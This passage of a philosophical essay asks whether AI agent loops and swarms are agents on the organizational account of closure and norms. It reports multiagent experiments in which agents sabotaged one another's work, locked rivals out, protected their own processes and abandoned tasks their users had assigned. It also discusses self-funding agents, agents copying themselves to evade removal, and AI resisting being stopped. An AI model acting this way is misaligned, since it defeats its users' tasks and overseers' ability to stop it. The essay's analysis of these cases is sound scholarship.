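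Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm of 45 agents with identical prompts that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents used a shared forum, reviewed one another's findings and built their own tools. Without assigned roles, they came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A swarm of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately with about a quarter as many tokens. Roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the code that the separate agents had to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. The specialists did not rely on one another much, since an agent that missed a flaw did not undermine the others' work.

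Anthropic then had swarms of between 10 and 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, which required more cooperation. Some swarms were told to form teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent as chief executive, but these differences had little effect. Agents running on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often produced conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared a lot of code and got most of their changes into the final version.

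The Sonnet 5 agents depended on one another's work, but the game they built together did nothing to maintain them. A group can divide its labour without having closure, as in Montévil and Mossio's example of hunters and cooks.

Copies of one model may also be too alike to divide up work on their own. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at the same time, 18 of them independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their code branch. Stored memory can gradually make agents more distinct. Masumori and colleagues found that what the OpenLife agents produced without an incoming message became easier to tell apart between early April and mid-May, although the agents still sounded much alike in conversation. The agents also took on different social positions, with sami addressed most often by other agents and liv addressing others most often. These positions don't show that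 either agent keeps the others running.

A seventh agent in OpenLife, kei, does real maintenance by applying changes to the code and settings under human supervision. The project has often added tools that the other agents requested, but those agents do not maintain kei in return.

The OpenLife agents also worked on a scheme for rescuing one another. Each agent would sign records of the others' memory, and a stored copy could move elsewhere only after the group agreed that a member's machine had failed. Masumori and colleagues describe these systems as incomplete. If they worked, the agents would actually be maintaining one another, but each would do the same job for the rest, as in the simplest autocatalytic sets, so the scheme would not add a division of labour.

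In at least one reported case, agents restored a constraint they shared. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of OpenAI agents eventually re-established its message board after OpenAI cleared it.

### Agents that defended their work

Repairing something after an opponent damages it looks much more like self-preservation than updating a task list does. In one experiment in Anthropic's study, agents repeatedly made such repairs. Three copies of one model had four hours to port the same Python program, each to a different language. The program was on a machine that all three could access, and each agent worked from its own machine. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

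The agents quickly began to treat one another's changes as deliberate interference. They sabotaged their rivals' work and protected their own running processes. Anthropic distinguished four outcomes: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then undone the lockout. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled.

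An agent that keeps restarting a process while others keep stopping it is maintaining something precarious. However, the disputed program was on the shared machine, and the agents' own loops did not depend on which language it was written in, so an agent could lose the dispute completely and keep running. This suggests that the agents were protecting their assigned tasks rather than themselves.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language performed best. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had assigned. An agreement among the agents could therefore override their attachment to a task. But giving up a task does not require an agent to give up its existence, so a better test of self-preservation would use a task that an agent could complete only by allowing its own loop to end.

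The conflict itself resembles a flame more than the agents do. Each act of sabotage prompted another, and a truce could end the fighting without any change to the agents' incompatible instructions, so the same set-up allowed both fighting and peace. Unlike a candle, which has to be lit, the conflict started reliably from the agents' instructions alone.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

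An animal that finds no food dies, and some developers have tried to give software a similar problem. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition that such an agent has to meet:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The right side is its total spending on model calls, outside tools, rented computers, payment fees and failed attempts. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues had found only limited evidence that agents could meet this condition for long in realistic settings.

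Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes Conway's Automaton as an open-source template for an agent that monitors its own digital wallet. Conway Research, which released the template, states its rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The program cuts the agent's spending when the balance is low and stops its loop when the balance reaches zero.

Another project, Build or Die, ran agents under the same rule. Its *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* reports that an agent called theking began selling data at one cent per request and, after 26 days, had reached 49 paid calls between itself and other agents. If these were all sales at the original price, it had earned 49 cents. The customers were other agents on the platform, so such sales moved money within the group without adding any. OpenLife's one sale brought in $5 from a stranger, but that would cover only a third of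 a day's allowance.

Suppose an agent did earn enough. Its credit for model calls would not run down while it was idle, but the rent on its computer would still fall due, and a hosting company will eventually delete the files of a customer who doesn't pay. By paying its own rent, the agent would therefore prevent a real loss, and its activity would form a circle: the files would guide its work, the work would earn the rent, and the rent would preserve the files.

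This would make the agent a more convincing example of a flame-like system than an agent that only updates its notes, but it would not give the agent closure. Money is a supply because the agent spends it, just as a flame burns the wax it has melted. The computer and files are constraints, but the hosting company takes the last step in keeping the computer running. The agent only pays the company, so the dependence is indirect, as it is when a loop requests a new login key from an online service.

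People can also cancel the threat, as the OpenLife researchers did by paying an allowance. Qu and colleagues point out that shutting down an agent's machine can stop the agent, however much money it has. The first season of Build or Die is now offline, so its agents can no longer use their balances to buy running time there.

Qu and colleagues consider agents that avoid this by copying themselves to new machines faster than people can remove them. Such a population would be harder to stop, but it would still run on rented machines that people build and repair.

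### What a swarm makes and what it leaves alone

The documented swarms produce more of their own constraints than conversation loops or retry cycles do. The table shows to what extent they do so and what preserves each constraint when the agents are idle.

| Constraint | The swarm's part in it | What preserves it when the agents are idle |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, logs and handbooks | Makes them | Storage |
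| Background scripts and scheduled jobs | Makes some of them | The operating system and OpenClaw |
| New tools and shared procedures | Makes some of them | Storage |
| Operating instructions and persona | Edits files that others set up | Storage |
| Time between heartbeats | Edits it, in OpenLife | OpenClaw's settings |
| The agent platform | Requests changes, in OpenLife | Its developers and operators |
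| Model weights | Never touches them | The companies that supply or host the model |
| Computers and electricity | At most pays for them | Hosting and power companies |

Closure allows outside constraints, so the bottom rows are a smaller obstacle to it than the last column. Nearly everything the swarms make would last without them, at least for a while, and the parts they make rarely maintain one another.

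An engineer could probably change this on a small scale with existing software by removing the heartbeat and having an agent renew its own schedule from its own notes. If the notes and the schedule then both deteriorated without the agent's activity, they might satisfy the definition of closure. But they would be a tiny closed set inside a system that other people built and maintain, whereas a bacterium's closed set includes most of the bacterium.

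## What agency requires on the organizational account

On the organizational account, which explains organisms by the way their parts maintain one another, closure gives a system something to act for, but the system must also act to be an agent. Closure alone would therefore not make a swarm an agent. The autocatalytic set of three molecules has closure but does nothing to its surroundings, and an ecosystem might also have closure without being an agent.

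In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) spell out what agency requires. They were dissatisfied with the definitions common in AI, such as the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which counts as an agent anything that we can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. That definition doesn't help much unless we already know what acting is. Barandiaran and colleagues start from the rough idea, shared by most definitions, that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. From this they derive three conditions, which they consider necessary for agency and jointly sufficient for its simplest form.

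### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Individuality means that the system itself determines what belongs to it and what belongs to its surroundings. A gas in a container fails this condition because the walls determine where the gas ends. A workplace made up of a table, a lamp and a computer also fails, because it is one system only for the person who finds it convenient to treat it as one. If an observer always had to draw the boundary, the observer would have to be an individual too, which would require another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end.

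Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. This is hard to define. If the active side were whichever one supplied the energy, a gliding bird would barely be acting, since the wind does most of the work. Measuring statistical influence doesn't solve the problem, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way for nearly the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore use three equations:

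dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. In the first two equations, the changes in S and E each depend on both states. The third equation adds the agent's contribution, which is that its own state changes p, which stands for some of the conditions in Q, during some interval T. For example, a diver's muscles end the contact with the rock, and the first two equations then describe the fall. An agent makes such changes repeatedly but not all the time, and in the extreme case it may only be able to break off the interaction.

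A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the asymmetry condition. The kitten is an individual, and the warmth is good for it, but the mother controls the interaction.

Normativity means the system regulates its interactions by a standard that comes from within. A Parkinson's tremor originates in the person's own body, but it follows no such standard, so it is not an action. A standard also has to allow for failure. A bacterium can fail to find food, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, similarly distinguishes agents, which have norms, from other physical systems, which have only laws.

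These conditions apply to each kind of interaction separately. A bacterium may be an agent with respect to swimming but not with respect to the water that seeps through its membrane.

### How closure supplies an individual and its norms

Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition of agency begins with a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other process in the network and makes at least one other possible, and each would run down if cut off from the rest. These dependencies determine what belongs to the system, so no observer has to decide. Sunlight affects a plant but doesn't depend on it, so sunlight is part of the plant's environment.

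The network also determines what counts as failure. Christensen and Bickhard (2002), in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, imagine a system of three processes, A, B and C, that sustain one another. A can continue only while B and C each stay within a certain range, and B and C have similar requirements. These limits are the system's norms, because the system breaks down when its processes go outside them.

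This approach can also explain why some failures are worse than others. A stopped heart is fatal because the body's cells need the blood it pumps, and every other process needs the cells. Mild short-sightedness directly affects only what an animal does by sight, and the animal may be able to compensate by relying more on its hearing.

A rock has no norms of this kind. It holds together without doing any work, and splitting it produces two smaller rocks, whereas splitting a cell at random usually kills it. A knife has a standard to meet, but that standard comes from outside the knife. Mossio and Bich point out that a knife's purpose is not to maintain itself, while on their account an organism's purpose is its own continued existence.

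These ideas are difficult to combine because Barandiaran and colleagues define their network in terms of processes, whereas Montévil and Mossio define closure in terms of constraints. Taken literally, the first definition includes a candle flame, because melting, vaporising and burning each depend on another of these processes and would soon stop without it. The flame would then be an individual with norms of its own. To avoid this result, we have to require closure among constraints, as Moreno and Mossio do, and the rest of this section uses that stricter requirement.

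### What action adds

An organizationally closed system could survive without ever adjusting to change if it lived in a sheltered place where food always arrived. Di Paolo had earlier made this objection to Maturana and Varela's theory of self-production, which explained how a system maintains itself but not how it adapts.

In Moreno and Mossio's theory, agency is the part of closure that involves the outside world. A system acts when constraints it produces control its interaction with its surroundings and thereby help maintain the system. A plant growing towards the light and a rabbit looking for food both qualify, and neither has to form an intention. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly require that when an agent changes its interaction with its surroundings, the change helps maintain some of the processes that make up the agent.

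Bickhard puts more weight on having alternatives. A bacterium swims while it is heading towards more sugar. When it is heading towards less, it tumbles, which points it in a new direction. Swimming helps it only in the first case, so it maintains itself by switching between the two activities. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the system maintains its ability to maintain itself. Many bacteria can also switch from one sugar to another, but a candle running out of wax can't switch to another fuel.

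*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) describes how a bacterium switches from swimming to tumbling. When chemicals outside the cell activate a receptor, a protein called CheY gains a phosphate group, detaches from the receptor and attaches to the motor that turns the flagella, the filaments that propel the cell. The motor changes from counter-clockwise to clockwise rotation, and the cell starts to tumble. The cell's metabolism makes CheY and supplies the energy, but the switch depends on the change in CheY, not on how much of it the cell produces.

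Bich and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic stability, in which a disturbance spreads through a system and the system's ordinary interactions absorb it. A flame that steadies itself after a draught has dynamic stability. Regulation requires second-order constraints, which control the constraints that do the basic work of maintaining the system. Bich and colleagues give five requirements for it:

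1. The organism produces the regulating parts itself.
2. These parts operate independently of the activity that they regulate, and at a different pace.
3. A change in conditions sets them off, not a change in their own quantity.
4. They switch the organism between different ways of working.
5. The new way of working copes with the new conditions.

Software can easily meet most of these requirements. Suppose a harness switches to a second language model whenever the first stops responding. A separate piece of code detects the change and selects a working alternative. But an engineer wrote that code, so the loop fails the first requirement.

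Barandiaran and colleagues are more wary of dedicated regulators. They argue that an adjustment has to come from the system as a whole, because a controller that follows a fixed norm regardless of the agent's condition is in effect an outside constraint. This is a problem for the standard example, bacterial swimming, because in the classical model the steering mechanism works independently of metabolism and would respond to sugar in the same way whether or not the cell was short of food. Their clear case of an agent is a bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism, and they leave open whether reflexes count as agency.

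It seems more reasonable to require only that the rest of the organism builds and maintains the regulator, and that the regulator helps maintain the organism. Otherwise, much of what simple organisms do would not count as action. This weaker requirement would still exclude the harness that switches models.

*Biological agency*, a paper on the use of the concept in evolutionary biology, rejects this whole way of thinking as theoretically unsound. It argues against the claim that bodily mechanisms and natural selection can't explain agency. The three conditions don't imply that claim. The account of CheY describes a mechanism, and a bacterium could meet all three conditions even if natural selection fully explained how it came to do so.

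### Testing a flame, a hurricane, a droplet and a bacterium

A candle flame fails the individuality condition on the stricter reading, because it has no differentiated constraints that maintain one another. It also does poorly on asymmetry. Its heat draws in air, but this is part of the continuous interaction that the first two equations describe. Nothing in the flame changes the terms of that interaction when conditions worsen.

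A hurricane is harder to judge. The air it moistens weakens later downdraughts, which changes the conditions under which wind and sea affect each other. That could count as a change in p. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so their equations don't settle whether this counts.

A clearer objection to calling a hurricane an agent is that the surrounding winds largely determine its path, and it doesn't turn back when they carry it over land. Dynamic stability, rather than regulation, explains how its wind can recover from a small disturbance.

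Some oil droplets look more like agents because they propel themselves. In 2007 the chemist Martin Hanczyc and colleagues described droplets that move through water because a chemical reaction at their surface makes the surface tension uneven, which sets the oil circulating and pushes the droplet along. The movement brings the droplet into fresh solution, where the reaction can continue. According to *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?*, similar self-propelled materials can follow gradients, avoid obstacles and coordinate in groups.

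The droplet has a sharp boundary, but surface tension would hold it together even if it were motionless. Barandiaran and colleagues don't consider a force that holds parts together enough for individuality, because an atomic nucleus would then count as an individual. The droplet comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition, since its own chemistry drives its movement.

The droplet fails the condition about norms because it doesn't need to move to persist. Its movement helps the reaction continue, and the reaction keeps it moving, so the motion sustains itself as a flame does. But when the fuel runs out, the droplet stops and remains a droplet, whereas a bacterium that stops obtaining food eventually dies or, at best, becomes dormant.

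The bacterium meets all three conditions when it swims towards food. Its enzymes and membrane maintain one another, its receptors and flagella change how it interacts with its surroundings, and the food it reaches helps to maintain all these parts. A droplet might follow a similar path through a dish, so an observer who saw only their movements could mistake one for the other.

### Does a flame need oxygen as a cell needs food?

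A critic could object that this comparison unfairly favours the bacterium. A flame goes out without oxygen and a cell dies without food, so it looks arbitrary to say that only the cell has a need. *Living systems* observes that nobody describes a flame as consuming wax in order to preserve itself. That is true, but the way we talk may reflect a prejudice in favour of living things.

Bickhard accepts much of the objection. In his account, anything that helps maintain a system far from equilibrium serves a function for that system. The air current therefore serves a function for the flame, just as swimming does for the bacterium. If "needing" something only means being unable to continue without it, the flame needs oxygen in the same sense that the cell needs food.

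A flame and a bacterium respond differently when their supplies run low. With less oxygen, a flame produces less heat, which weakens the current that brings in oxygen and tends to make the shortage worse. A bacterium that is heading away from sugar changes direction, which may take it back towards more and so relieve the shortage. Flames do recover from some disturbances, but they have no alternative way of obtaining oxygen.

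The cell's need for food also has more structure than the flame's need for oxygen. A flame short of oxygen burns less well, whereas a cell uses food to renew many parts with different jobs. A food shortage can therefore damage one part before another, and the cell can sometimes make up for the damage.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, instead require two processes that support and limit each other, as in Deacon's autogen. This would exclude the flame, which has no second process to limit how fast it uses its wax. But limiting consumption doesn't by itself involve acting on the surroundings.

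These differences justify treating the bacterium as an agent and the flame as a simpler kind of system. They don't prove that survival is good for the bacterium, and García-Valdecasas's objection that closure doesn't supply a beneficiary still applies. Someone who accepts that objection can keep the three conditions but should read "norm" as a limit on what the system can survive rather than as something it ought to do.

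### How the AI loops compare

The table applies the three conditions to all seven systems. For the AI loops, it uses the results about closure from the earlier sections.

| System | Is it an individual? | Is it an active source of interaction? | Does it regulate itself by its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | No | No | No |
| Hurricane | Doubtful, since it has only the beginnings of a division of labour | Doubtful | No | No |
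| Self-propelled droplet | No | Partly, since it drives its own movement | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation loop | No, since at most its style maintains itself | Barely, though the models can sometimes end it | No | No |
| Retry cycle | No, since it is a mere cycle or, in a retry storm, flame-like | A stuck agent acts on its tools, but a storm doesn't regulate its traffic | No | No |
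| Persistent swarm | Not on the evidence so far | Yes, judged by behaviour | Mostly no, since people set the tasks and budgets | Not on the evidence so far |

Strictly, a system that fails the individuality condition can't meet the other two, because there is no individual for the activity or the norms to belong to. The asymmetry entries for the AI loops therefore describe only behavior, but they still show that AI agents do best on asymmetry, which might seem the hardest condition for a program. Agents in a swarm send messages, edit files and start other programs, and they can change how they interact with their surroundings in far more ways than a bacterium can. They fall short on individuality, which most people take for granted when they call something an agent.

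Christensen and Bickhard describe a case that resembles the conversation loop. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the sound that the loudspeaker plays and feeds it back through the amplifier, producing a howl. The howl helps to sustain itself, but the amplifier does almost all the work of sustaining it. In a conversation loop, each message likewise helps to produce the next, while the harness and the computers do the work of keeping the exchange going. A cell, by contrast, contains the machinery that converts its food into useful work.

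The accounting agent that got stuck on a corrupted record shows why activity alone is not enough for agency. It affected its surroundings a great deal, but the standard it failed to meet came from the company, which wanted its records corrected. The agent's attempts to correct the record did nothing to maintain the agent itself.

It also received feedback from each failed attempt. This does not by itself show self-regulation, though people sometimes read it that way. Bich and colleagues point out that feedback can depend on a single constraint that the loop does not maintain. Here that constraint was the harness, which would have stayed in place if the errors had stopped.

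The swarms come closest to having norms of their own when their activity affects whether they can continue. An OpenLife agent that woke less often when its money was low would be changing how it interacts with its surroundings in a way that prolonged its own activity. But the researchers set the budget rule and could relax it. Conway's Automaton cuts its spending when its balance falls, but its designers wrote that rule. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a function someone has given it to optimise, is not a model of agency.

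The organizational account doesn't require an agent to be alive or its processes to be chemical. It leaves open the possibility that habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices could also form self-sustaining networks, so a software network is not excluded in principle. Suppose a swarm's notes and its schedule each lapsed unless the other helped renew it, and the agents changed their waking times or messages to keep both going. The swarm would then have a fair claim to meet all three conditions for agency in those interactions, even if people still supplied its models and computers.

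## Whether an AI loop without closure could still be an agent

The organizational account supports a short argument against calling today's AI loops agents:

1. An agent must have norms of its own, by which its actions succeed or fail.
2. Only a system with closure has norms of its own.
3. Conversation loops, retry cycles and the swarms documented so far lack closure.
4. So none of them is an agent.

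The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The third premise has the most evidence, although an engineer might make it false for a small swarm by having the swarm's notes and schedule renew each other. The first two are philosophical claims, and many philosophers who write about AI reject one or the other.

### The case for the argument

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) tests language models against three conditions for agency, which are individuality, asymmetry and norms. A model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce itself, and running it doesn't change it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The model fails the norms condition because engineers chose the measure of error that its training reduces.

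Barandiaran and Almendros reach a more mixed verdict on asymmetry. A model waits for a prompt, but the memory, tools and other additions that turn it into an agent loop let it influence what it does next. They compare the loop to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs to act on later. But the hero is alive and had purposes before he wrote any notes, and they think the loop lacks this.

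Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models lack norms, partly because a model doesn't notice its own mistakes unless prompted to look. This is weaker evidence about an agent loop, where the harness returns error messages without anybody asking. The version they published in 2025 also discusses models trained to check their own reasoning. They reply that such training gives the output the structure of purposeful behaviour, but the model still has no concern for whether it achieves the goal. They therefore call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. Their argument now depends more on whether errors matter to a system than on whether it can detect them.

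Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing programs with organisms. He argues partly that programs are not precarious, because they persist without doing any work. He adds that software does not build the machine that runs it, whereas the molecules that read a cell's genes are themselves products of that reading. He also argues that a program operates in a "small world" of problems that people have already defined for it, while an organism has to work out what is relevant in a much larger one.

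The first two contrasts fit most AI loops well, but the third now fits poorly. Jaeger expected AI to keep relying on people to mediate its effects on the world, but the accounting agent that got stuck on a corrupted record disrupted live transactions without anyone relaying its output. An agent with a command line and an internet connection also meets many problems that nobody defined in advance. Jaeger could fairly reply that people still supplied the command line. He has not softened his position. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that agency is fundamentally not computational.

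Both papers make a good case that language models differ from organisms. But the argument also depends on the claim that agency requires the kind of norms organisms have, which the papers support less well.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the first premise. He said we take the "intentional stance" when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to capture the queen than by trying to follow its calculations. If such predictions work reliably, the system has goals in the only sense Dennett thought necessary, whether or not its existence depends on achieving them.

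Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses this idea to define the minimum for agency. A table has no goals because it does nothing. A pocket calculator has none either, because saying that it "wants" to get the sum right doesn't help us predict what it will display. The same reasoning excludes a retry storm, because the arithmetic of the queue already predicts everything the storm does, without our saying that it wants to keep the server busy. Knowing that the accounting agent was trying to correct a record does help, because we can then predict that it will probably try again if an attempt fails.

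Beyond this minimum, Dung describes agency along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** how consistently the system seeks some states and avoids others, and whether it weighs up outcomes before acting.
- **Autonomy:** whether it can start its own activity and learn from experience.
- **Efficacy:** whether it can affect the world without a person acting for it.
- **Planning:** how far ahead it can arrange its actions.
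- **Intentionality:** whether it acts for reasons that it can reflect on.

An unaided chatbot has little autonomy because it does nothing until somebody sends a message. A loop that runs on a timer every half hour has more, though people set the timer.

The usual objection is that this counts too many things as agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that the concept of agency is no longer useful for telling systems apart if we apply it wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, which would include any thermostat. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares an AI system to a recording of a witness in court. The recording can produce the same words as the witness, but only the witness is answerable to the standards those words express.

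Comparing an agent loop to a recording is unfair, because an agent changes its next command when the last one fails. The paper also argues that the loop's resemblance to agency breaks down in new situations, under attack, or when objectives conflict. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language-model agents sustain coherent goals, even with external memory. These are real problems for attributing goals to a particular system, but we find them by watching its behavior. They don't show that a system with steady goals would still need closure to be an agent.

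Dennett himself later required more of a mind than behavior that the intentional stance can predict. According to *Desire homuncularism*, he suggested in 2017 that a genuine mind must be made of parts that have their own simpler forms of caring and agency, an idea he took from Terrence Deacon. This brings his later view of minds closer to Jaeger's, although the intentional stance still works as a method of prediction.

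### Norms that come from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) accepts the first premise and denies the second. A glacier affects its surroundings but can't do so well or badly, so it isn't an agent. A heart can pump well or badly, but it isn't an agent either. Butlin argues that an agent also needs a history of learning in which it could exploit how its outputs affected its later inputs.

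Two AI systems illustrate the difference. AlexNet learned to label pictures. In training it received a picture, gave an answer and then received the correct label, and its answer made no difference to which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari games, in which every move changes the situation and the only feedback is the score. A move that earns nothing may be the only way to reach a large reward. DQN therefore estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and adjusts the estimate after each move in the direction of

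R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the best action available there. γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose going through a door earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the system has learned what the treasure is worth, the error for going through the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate for the door rises towards 9, and it comes to prefer the door to a move that earns one point immediately but leads to no further reward. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and on this account DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not.

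A language model that has only learned to predict the next word is like AlexNet, since its predictions in training don't affect the text it sees next. Many newer models, like DQN, have also been trained by reinforcement learning, in their case on long chains of reasoning. In that training, each step becomes part of the input to the next, and the reward depends on how good the whole chain is. That seems to meet Butlin's condition. The model would remain an agent after training stopped, because its outputs would still result from what it learned that way.

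One objection is that the norms in such a case belong to the company that chose the reward. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI has genuine agency partly because it works within objectives that people programmed. But a bird can learn to pick out the red pellets because it likes them, even though it didn't choose which foods taste good to it. Even *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which holds that an agent's norms come from its need to maintain itself, grants that reinforcement learning captures an important part of normativity, because evaluation is built into the system's interaction with its surroundings.

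"Norms of its own" can therefore mean two things. A standard can be a system's own because learning built it into how the system works, or because the system will cease to exist if it doesn't meet the standard. A trained model can have learned standards without having any that its existence depends on. If learned standards are enough for agency, the second premise is false. If agency requires standards that a system must meet to keep existing, the second premise is plausible, but then the first premise comes close to assuming that agents have to be like organisms.

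Butlin's account also has an awkward result. Butlin accepts that an exact copy of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent, because it would have learned nothing. On the organizational account, it would be an agent as soon as it went looking for food, because its organs would already be maintaining one another. That seems the better answer, and it suggests that a history of learning is not necessary for agency, though it could still be sufficient.

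### When a group is an agent as well as its members

Companies and states are another difficulty for the second premise. They make decisions, keep to them for years and act on them, but a company is no more closed in the strict sense than Montévil and Mossio's hunters and cooks. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count such groups as agents if they have something like beliefs and goals and can act on them. A group forms its beliefs and goals through a procedure that combines its members' views.

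This involves more than adding up the members. For example, suppose three AI agents have to decide whether to report a suspected security flaw. They have agreed to report it only if it is real and an attacker could exploit it.

| | Is the flaw real? | Could an attacker exploit it? | Should we report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
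| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each agent's own view is consistent. The group can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from the answers. It will then report the flaw, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit draw on cases like this to argue that a group can have attitudes that don't simply match those of its members. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* extends the comparison and treats both organised groups and some AI systems as non-human, goal-directed agents.

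Whether a swarm is an agent is a separate question from whether its members are. A bacterium is an agent although none of its molecules is, and a traffic jam has no skill even if every driver in it does. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that behaviour is an especially unreliable guide to agency in nested systems like these, where one system works inside another.

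The same distinction applies to a loop with only one model. On Butlin's account, the running model is the natural candidate for agency because the model did the learning. But the model is idle between calls. The notes, timer and tools that let it pursue a task for days belong to the loop, so the loop would score higher than the model alone on Dung's dimensions of autonomy, efficacy and planning.

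Anthropic's swarm of 45 agents, which shared a forum while searching for security flaws, shows how far the verdicts can differ.

| Account | Is each member an agent? | Is the swarm an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational account | No, because it lacks closure | No, because its members don't maintain one another |
| Intentional stance | Yes, if the goal of finding flaws helps to predict what it does | Yes, if a goal for the whole group predicts something that the members' separate goals don't |
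| Butlin | Probably, if it had reinforcement learning on tasks with several steps | No, unless the group learned as a unit from feedback on its joint results |
| List and Pettit | Yes, if its beliefs and goals are reasonably coherent | Only if some procedure turns the members' findings into a coherent view on which the group acts |

The shared forum might be the beginning of such a procedure, but a forum can also hold contradictory findings indefinitely.

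All of these verdicts are compatible with the same facts about the swarm. The organizational account is meant to explain how success and failure can matter to a system, while the other three are mainly meant to explain and predict a system's behavior. The argument from lack of closure therefore shows that AI loops are not agents in the way a bacterium is, but it doesn't rule out that they are agents in another sense that should concern the people who run them.

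### What depends on the answer

The classification matters when somebody has to stop a loop. A flame doesn't resist having its fuel cut off, and neither does a retry storm. A system that pursues a goal might resist being stopped, even without closure, if it can detect the threat and continuing to run would help it reach the goal. In Anthropic's experiment with rival programming tasks, the agents protected their running processes from one another, apparently for the sake of their tasks. Dung suggests that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all affect how likely an AI is to seek power, and a system can have all four without maintaining any of its own parts.

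*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) recommends prohibiting AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and auditing energy use worldwide to detect emerging agency. Such an audit might find a system that had begun to supply its own power. But every AI agent described so far has run on electricity its owner paid for, and the audit would miss such an agent even if it did serious harm.

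Long persistence is also not evidence of a drive to survive. Jaeger regards staying alive as an organism's primary goal, but an AI swarm can run for months because a timer keeps triggering it. Butlin discusses an old example from the philosophy of biology, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anybody who tries to mend it. The leak lasts because of its own effects, but nobody thinks it is trying to last.

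An AI loop that is an agent may still not be responsible for the harm it causes. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares artificial agents to infants and complex animals, which act intentionally without being morally responsible. If the loop is not an agent, only the people and companies that built it, configured it or left it running can be responsible.

List worries about responsibility gaps, in which an autonomous system causes harm and no person seems properly to blame. As *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* describes his proposal, regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to be moral or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. The paper, a reply to List, objects that the technical difficulties make designing a moral AI too much to ask. Whichever side is right, the law can deal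 with liability without first settling on a theory of agency. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that corporations and trusts have legal standing without being conscious, because this helps to organise liability and property. A court deciding who should pay the accounting agent's bill would have no reason to ask whether the agent has organizational closure.

Closure matters more to whether anything can be good or bad for the loop itself. On the organizational account, a loop without closure has nothing at stake. But most theories of wellbeing depend on mental states, not on closure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that many leading theories, taken together, imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, even if those systems are not conscious. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that wellbeing requires consciousness.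 According to Dung, the dominant view is that a being matters morally for its own sake only if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Dung adds that merely having goals is not enough. Showing that a swarm lacks closure removes one reason to think it could fare well or badly, but anyone who believes its members have desires or feelings still has another.

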